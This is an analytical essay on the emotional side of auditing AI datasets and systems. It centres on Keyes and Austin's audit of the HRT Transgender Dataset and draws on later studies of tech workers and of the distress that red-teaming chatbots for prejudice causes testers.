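Better records and firmer duties for suppliers would have made the HRT Transgender Dataset easier to audit, but no less upsetting. Keyes and Austin think audit designers should care about this because auditing can hurt auditors, and because auditors' feelings can reveal things that a checklist misses. The evidence for the first claim is much better than for the second.

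### What Keyes and Austin felt

Keyes felt "suspicion and (frankly) paranoia" when making the public records request. They doubted that the university had lost its early emails and wondered whether the administrator was withholding something. An earlier attempt to get records from their own university, during a fight over trans healthcare, had made them wary.

Keyes and Austin became angry when they received the emails and could compare them with what the laboratory had told the public. They say the anger took a toll on them but also gave them the energy to read more closely. They draw on Hil Malatino, who describes "trans rage" as a common response to institutions that treat trans people as less than human, and as a possible source of insight.

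Tracing the copies brought more mixed feelings. The auditors felt frustrated and helpless when reusers wouldn't answer, and joyful, perhaps exultant, when they caught a misleading reply. They did much of this work on the phone to each other, so they could share each discovery and sympathise over the bad ones. They also felt a connection with the trans reuser who had decided against using the dataset. But they kept opening papers and finding people's "before" and "after" pictures side by side, which spoiled some of the pleasure.

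Keyes found the videos painful to watch. YouTube starts playing a video as soon as the page loads, so the auditors couldn't look up who had posted one without watching it. Keyes began to compare themself with the people on screen, and their transition with the tidy progress shown in the timelines. "I could never look like her," they wrote in their journal about one woman. "I'd be such a disappointment."

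Austin had avoided such videos during their transition, partly because they already knew other trans people. Austin's main reaction was disgust at how exposed the video makers had become. The makers had accepted the known risks of posting, such as ridicule and violence, but couldn't have predicted this exposure.

Anger and solidarity seem to have helped the audit by keeping the auditors reading and searching. Suspicion was less clearly helpful. The emails contradicted much of the laboratory's public account, but Keyes and Austin report nothing to suggest that the records office hid anything. The self-comparison doesn't appear to have led to any finding, and was simply a burden.

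Earlier auditors had also written about distress. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) audited LAION-400M, a collection of about 414 million captioned images from the web, and found pornography and images of rape. They and the colleagues who helped them had bouts of nausea and headaches, and they worked away from their offices so that co-workers wouldn't see the screen. They also say that other AI researchers often greet such audits with hostility, which discourages people from doing more of them. If so, the emotional strain is a problem for auditing in general as well as for individual auditors.

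### Why employees might have it worse

Keyes and Austin think they had two advantages over an internal auditor. They worked in a setting that valued criticism, at least in theory, and they didn't have to work with Ricanek afterwards, whereas an employee has to keep working with the people whose project they examined. Technology companies also tend to treat emotion as a hindrance and expect staff to control it. Keyes and Austin say they can't imagine looking the dataset's makers in the eye, hiding what they felt and carrying on as normal.

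An employee who shows anger risks becoming what Sara Ahmed calls a "killjoy", someone whose colleagues treat them as the problem for pointing one out. Keyes and Austin argue that this happens more to marginalised staff, because workplaces tend to protect the comfort of people with power. Raji and colleagues call the inclusion of these staff "essential", so the employees an audit most needs are also more likely to find the material painful and to suffer for saying so. Keyes says they saw this happen while working in the technology industry.

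An employee who hides their anger may understate the harm in the audit report, and has to cope alone. When a community refuses to admit that something hurtful has happened, people often experience the refusal as a second injury. When the refusal concerns their feelings, Keyes and Austin call it an "affective injustice", a term they take from the philosopher Amia Srinivasan. "Affect" here means feeling and bodily response.

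Keyes and Austin compare auditors to content moderators, who look at violent and abusive posts so that other users don't have to. An audit might similarly protect marginalised users only by "immiserating marginalized employees". Inviting more diverse people to take part could make this worse if nothing else changes.

Keyes and Austin distrust the obvious remedy of offering auditors counselling. They cite 2021 press reports about Google and Accenture, a Facebook contractor, and say the companies used therapy and "wellness" to play down harm and divert attention from it. Counselling may help someone endure a bad situation without changing it. They want the organisation to change, so that its goals, systems and values support people who care about one another.

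This is reasonable but vague. Keyes and Austin don't say whether auditors should be able to turn down a project, or whom they could go to if a manager punished them for being upset.

### Could emotion stop people building harmful systems?

The more hopeful half of the argument starts with what an audit is for. Frameworks such as SMACTR are meant to keep harmful systems from reaching the public, mostly by examining and fixing them. Keyes and Austin would rather "un-invent" such systems, a word they take from Donald MacKenzie's study of nuclear missile guidance. They mean changing an organisation so thoroughly that the idea of building a harmful system would make no sense to its developers.

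To do that, an organisation has to change what its developers take for granted. This is difficult because people rarely state these assumptions and may not know they hold them. Keyes and Austin draw on Alexis Shotwell's book *Knowing Otherwise*, which argues that implicit beliefs can become visible when a strong emotion or an unplanned reaction interrupts a habit. Shotwell calls this an "affective shock".

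Suppose a trans employee gets angry about a plan to collect transition videos, and the developer who proposed it becomes defensive. If the team asks why they disagree so strongly, it may learn that the developer assumed anything on YouTube was free to use. The team can then discuss that assumption, and the developer may not make it again on the next project.

Something like this may have happened to Ricanek during his phone call with the woman whose old images he had made public. But she was someone he had already harmed, not an auditor, and Keyes and Austin don't use the call as an example.

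Keyes and Austin support this step with theory but don't test it. Their own audit couldn't have tested it, since Ricanek didn't answer their questions and they had no contact with a team that was still designing something. Discomfort can also make developers feel accused, and they may then stop listening or learn to choose their words more carefully without changing their minds. Keyes and Austin expect some defensiveness and want teams to talk about it, but that only works if people are willing to talk.

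### Would anyone accept an emotional audit?

Strong feelings can bias an audit. Auditors who expect deception and enjoy exposing it have a motive to see it even where there is none. Keyes and Austin suggest that some reusers answered their questions "disingenuously, or deceptively", but a professor could easily forget giving a dataset to students years earlier.

This objection doesn't undermine their main findings, which rest on emails, video licences and a working link. Emotion influenced where the auditors looked, but they used documents to establish what they found. That seems a good way to use emotion in an audit, though Keyes and Austin would probably resist so neat a separation, since they think feeling is part of understanding.

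Raji and colleagues defend fixed audit procedures with an argument that Keyes and Austin don't answer. People are sometimes sceptical of audit results because audits depend on human judgement. Raji and colleagues cite surveys of tax compliance in several countries, which found that a fixed and vetted audit method was one of the best ways to get companies to respect the results and pay in full. In finance, audited companies tended to dismiss the results if they sensed dishonesty or secrecy in the method. The argument rests on procedural justice, the idea that a fair and thorough process makes its outcome legitimate. A developer who learned that the auditor had been furious throughout could easily use that as an excuse to ignore the report.

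But an organisation can follow a fixed procedure and still pay attention to feelings. It could schedule a debriefing at every stage and keep the auditors' journals separate from their findings. Raji and colleagues want a transparent method, so being open about the auditors' reactions might even increase trust. They might well accept this, as they reject the "view from nowhere" and tell auditors to watch for their own biases.

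In *Facing the Coded Gaze with Evocative Audits and Algorithmic Audits*, Joy Buolamwini (2022) suggests another way to combine emotion with measurement. Buolamwini argues that performance figures can prove that a system discriminates but don't show how this harms people. An "evocative audit" shows that harm, and includes a "counter-demo" that lets other people witness the system's failures. Buolamwini's examples are a 2018 study of commercial facial analysis and a companion work, *AI, Ain't I A Woman?*, which have reached over a million people.

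The emotion in evocative audits is mainly the audience's, and the measurements don't depend on it. This makes these audits easier to defend against accusations of bias, although an audit can reach a million people without changing a system.

### Do technology workers listen to experience?

The experience of two outsiders is weak evidence of how auditing affects employees. Keyes and Austin are trans and chose a dataset that was likely to upset them. Someone auditing the smile detector for Happy-Go-Lucky's photo booths would more likely be bored. Keyes and Austin's claims about life inside companies come from other people's research and Keyes's time in the industry.

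Later interviews with technology workers help fill the gap. For *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) interviewed 75 people between 2021 and 2023, including developers, researchers and activists. Most worked in companies, and 57 were men. Widder found that ethical claims gained some legitimacy when people quantified or automated them, while colleagues often dismissed claims based on personal experience.

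One engineer disliked model cards, the documents SMACTR relies on, because two people might fill them in differently. His team was trying to generate them automatically. Another engineer, the only woman on her team, once worked out how to complete the paperwork for a release, and her colleagues left it to her every time after that.

In Widder's most detailed case, a woman of colour worked on virtual reality software that showed users a pair of white hands. She asked for a choice of skin colours and for controls that someone with one hand could use. She first cited research suggesting that more inclusive products retain users. When that failed, she told her team how it felt to see white hands in place of her own. They replied that nobody had asked for the feature, and the software ended up with grey hands. She hadn't wanted to "rock the boat too much" because she worried that colleagues would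 attribute her concern to her identity.

This is close to what Keyes and Austin predicted, but it isn't a clear example of people trusting numbers over experience, because her appeal to research failed too. The team may simply not have wanted to do the work.

In a more encouraging example from Widder, a man developing a body-scanning product said he and his colleagues had tried the scanner on themselves. They recognised that a scan could motivate one person and worsen another's worries about their body, so they added a tutorial to prepare users for the results. The team members knew each other well and checked in outside work. This is the best support in these studies for the idea that feeling can improve a design, but it is one man's account of his own team, which wasn't conducting an audit.

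Widder looked for participants in a range of settings and found some through other participants, so the interviews can't show how often any of this happens. The study isn't fully independent of Keyes and Austin's paper, because Widder also relies on Ahmed and thanks Keyes for comments on a draft. But it adds testimony from many people inside the industry, which Keyes and Austin lacked.

### What testing does to the testers

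The best measurements of emotional strain come from a study of red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make an AI system produce harmful output. Red-teaming resembles SMACTR's Testing stage, which Keyes and Austin's audit didn't include. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. Many Koreans assume that people who attend these universities are less able. The participants spent 45 minutes testing chatbots for prejudice against people like themselves, and filled in psychological questionnaires before and after.

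| Measure | Change after the session | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotion | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Collective self-esteem (how people regard a group they belong to) | Fell | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | – |
| Positive emotion | No significant change | – |

The effect size is the average change divided by how much the change varied from person to person. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so the first two increases are large. The fall in collective self-esteem is the least certain result because it only just reached statistical significance. It came mainly from declines in how participants thought other people saw their group and in their sense of their own worth as members.

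Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One person's heart pounded, and others felt ashamed or feared for their future. Some took the chatbot's answers as society's hidden opinion. One participant said it felt "like the whole world is speaking to me".

But 14 participants said the session was too short, and most were willing to do it again. In interviews, they described pride in their skill, a better understanding of AI's faults and a sense that they were protecting others. Kim and colleagues call this empowerment. The evidence for empowerment is weaker than the evidence for distress, because it comes from what people said just afterwards and no questionnaire scores improved.

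The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of seeing prejudice against one's own group from the effect of reading offensive material in general. The researchers didn't follow up with the participants, and the distress may have faded within hours. But they screened out seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, monitored participants for distress and offered a meditation break. A company that did none of this might see worse results. The participants also had to provoke the insults themselves, whereas Keyes and Austin were reading about what other people had done.

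Participants thought emotion made them better testers, and some said they used a familiar feeling of unease to decide which answers to pursue. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. But their own study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it can't show that the participants found more problems or judged them more accurately than outsiders would have.

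Kim and colleagues are more specific than Keyes and Austin about what an organisation should do. They recommend teaching testers beforehand that a chatbot can sound authoritative and still be wrong. They would also count a good answer from the system as a success, so that testers aren't rewarded only for finding insults. They want support for testers to continue after the session.

In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that employers should treat testers' mental health as a matter of workplace safety. They borrow ideas from actors, therapists, war photographers and content moderators, who also do distressing work. Actors, for instance, have routines for stepping out of a disturbing role and talking about it afterwards. Pendse and colleagues collected no new data from testers. They acknowledge that testers in a study by the AI company Anthropic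 felt positive about their tasks, so distress isn't inevitable.

Pendse and colleagues' discussion of counselling partly supports Keyes and Austin's distrust of it. They cite a study of content moderators in which those who talked to colleagues were less distressed, but those who used mental health services were not. This doesn't show that counselling fails, because the most distressed people may be the most likely to seek it, and moderators who had services available were also less distressed. Other research they cite found that some moderators didn't confide in the counsellors their employer provided, for fear that the counsellors would report back.

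Pendse and colleagues recommend confidential support from people who know the work, along with more secure employment, since many testers are contractors without health benefits. Keyes and Austin had supported each other on a small scale through regular meetings and long phone calls. Testers often sign confidentiality agreements that limit what they can say about their work, but Pendse and colleagues think these may not cover feelings. They suggest that testers from different companies meet to talk about how the job affects them.
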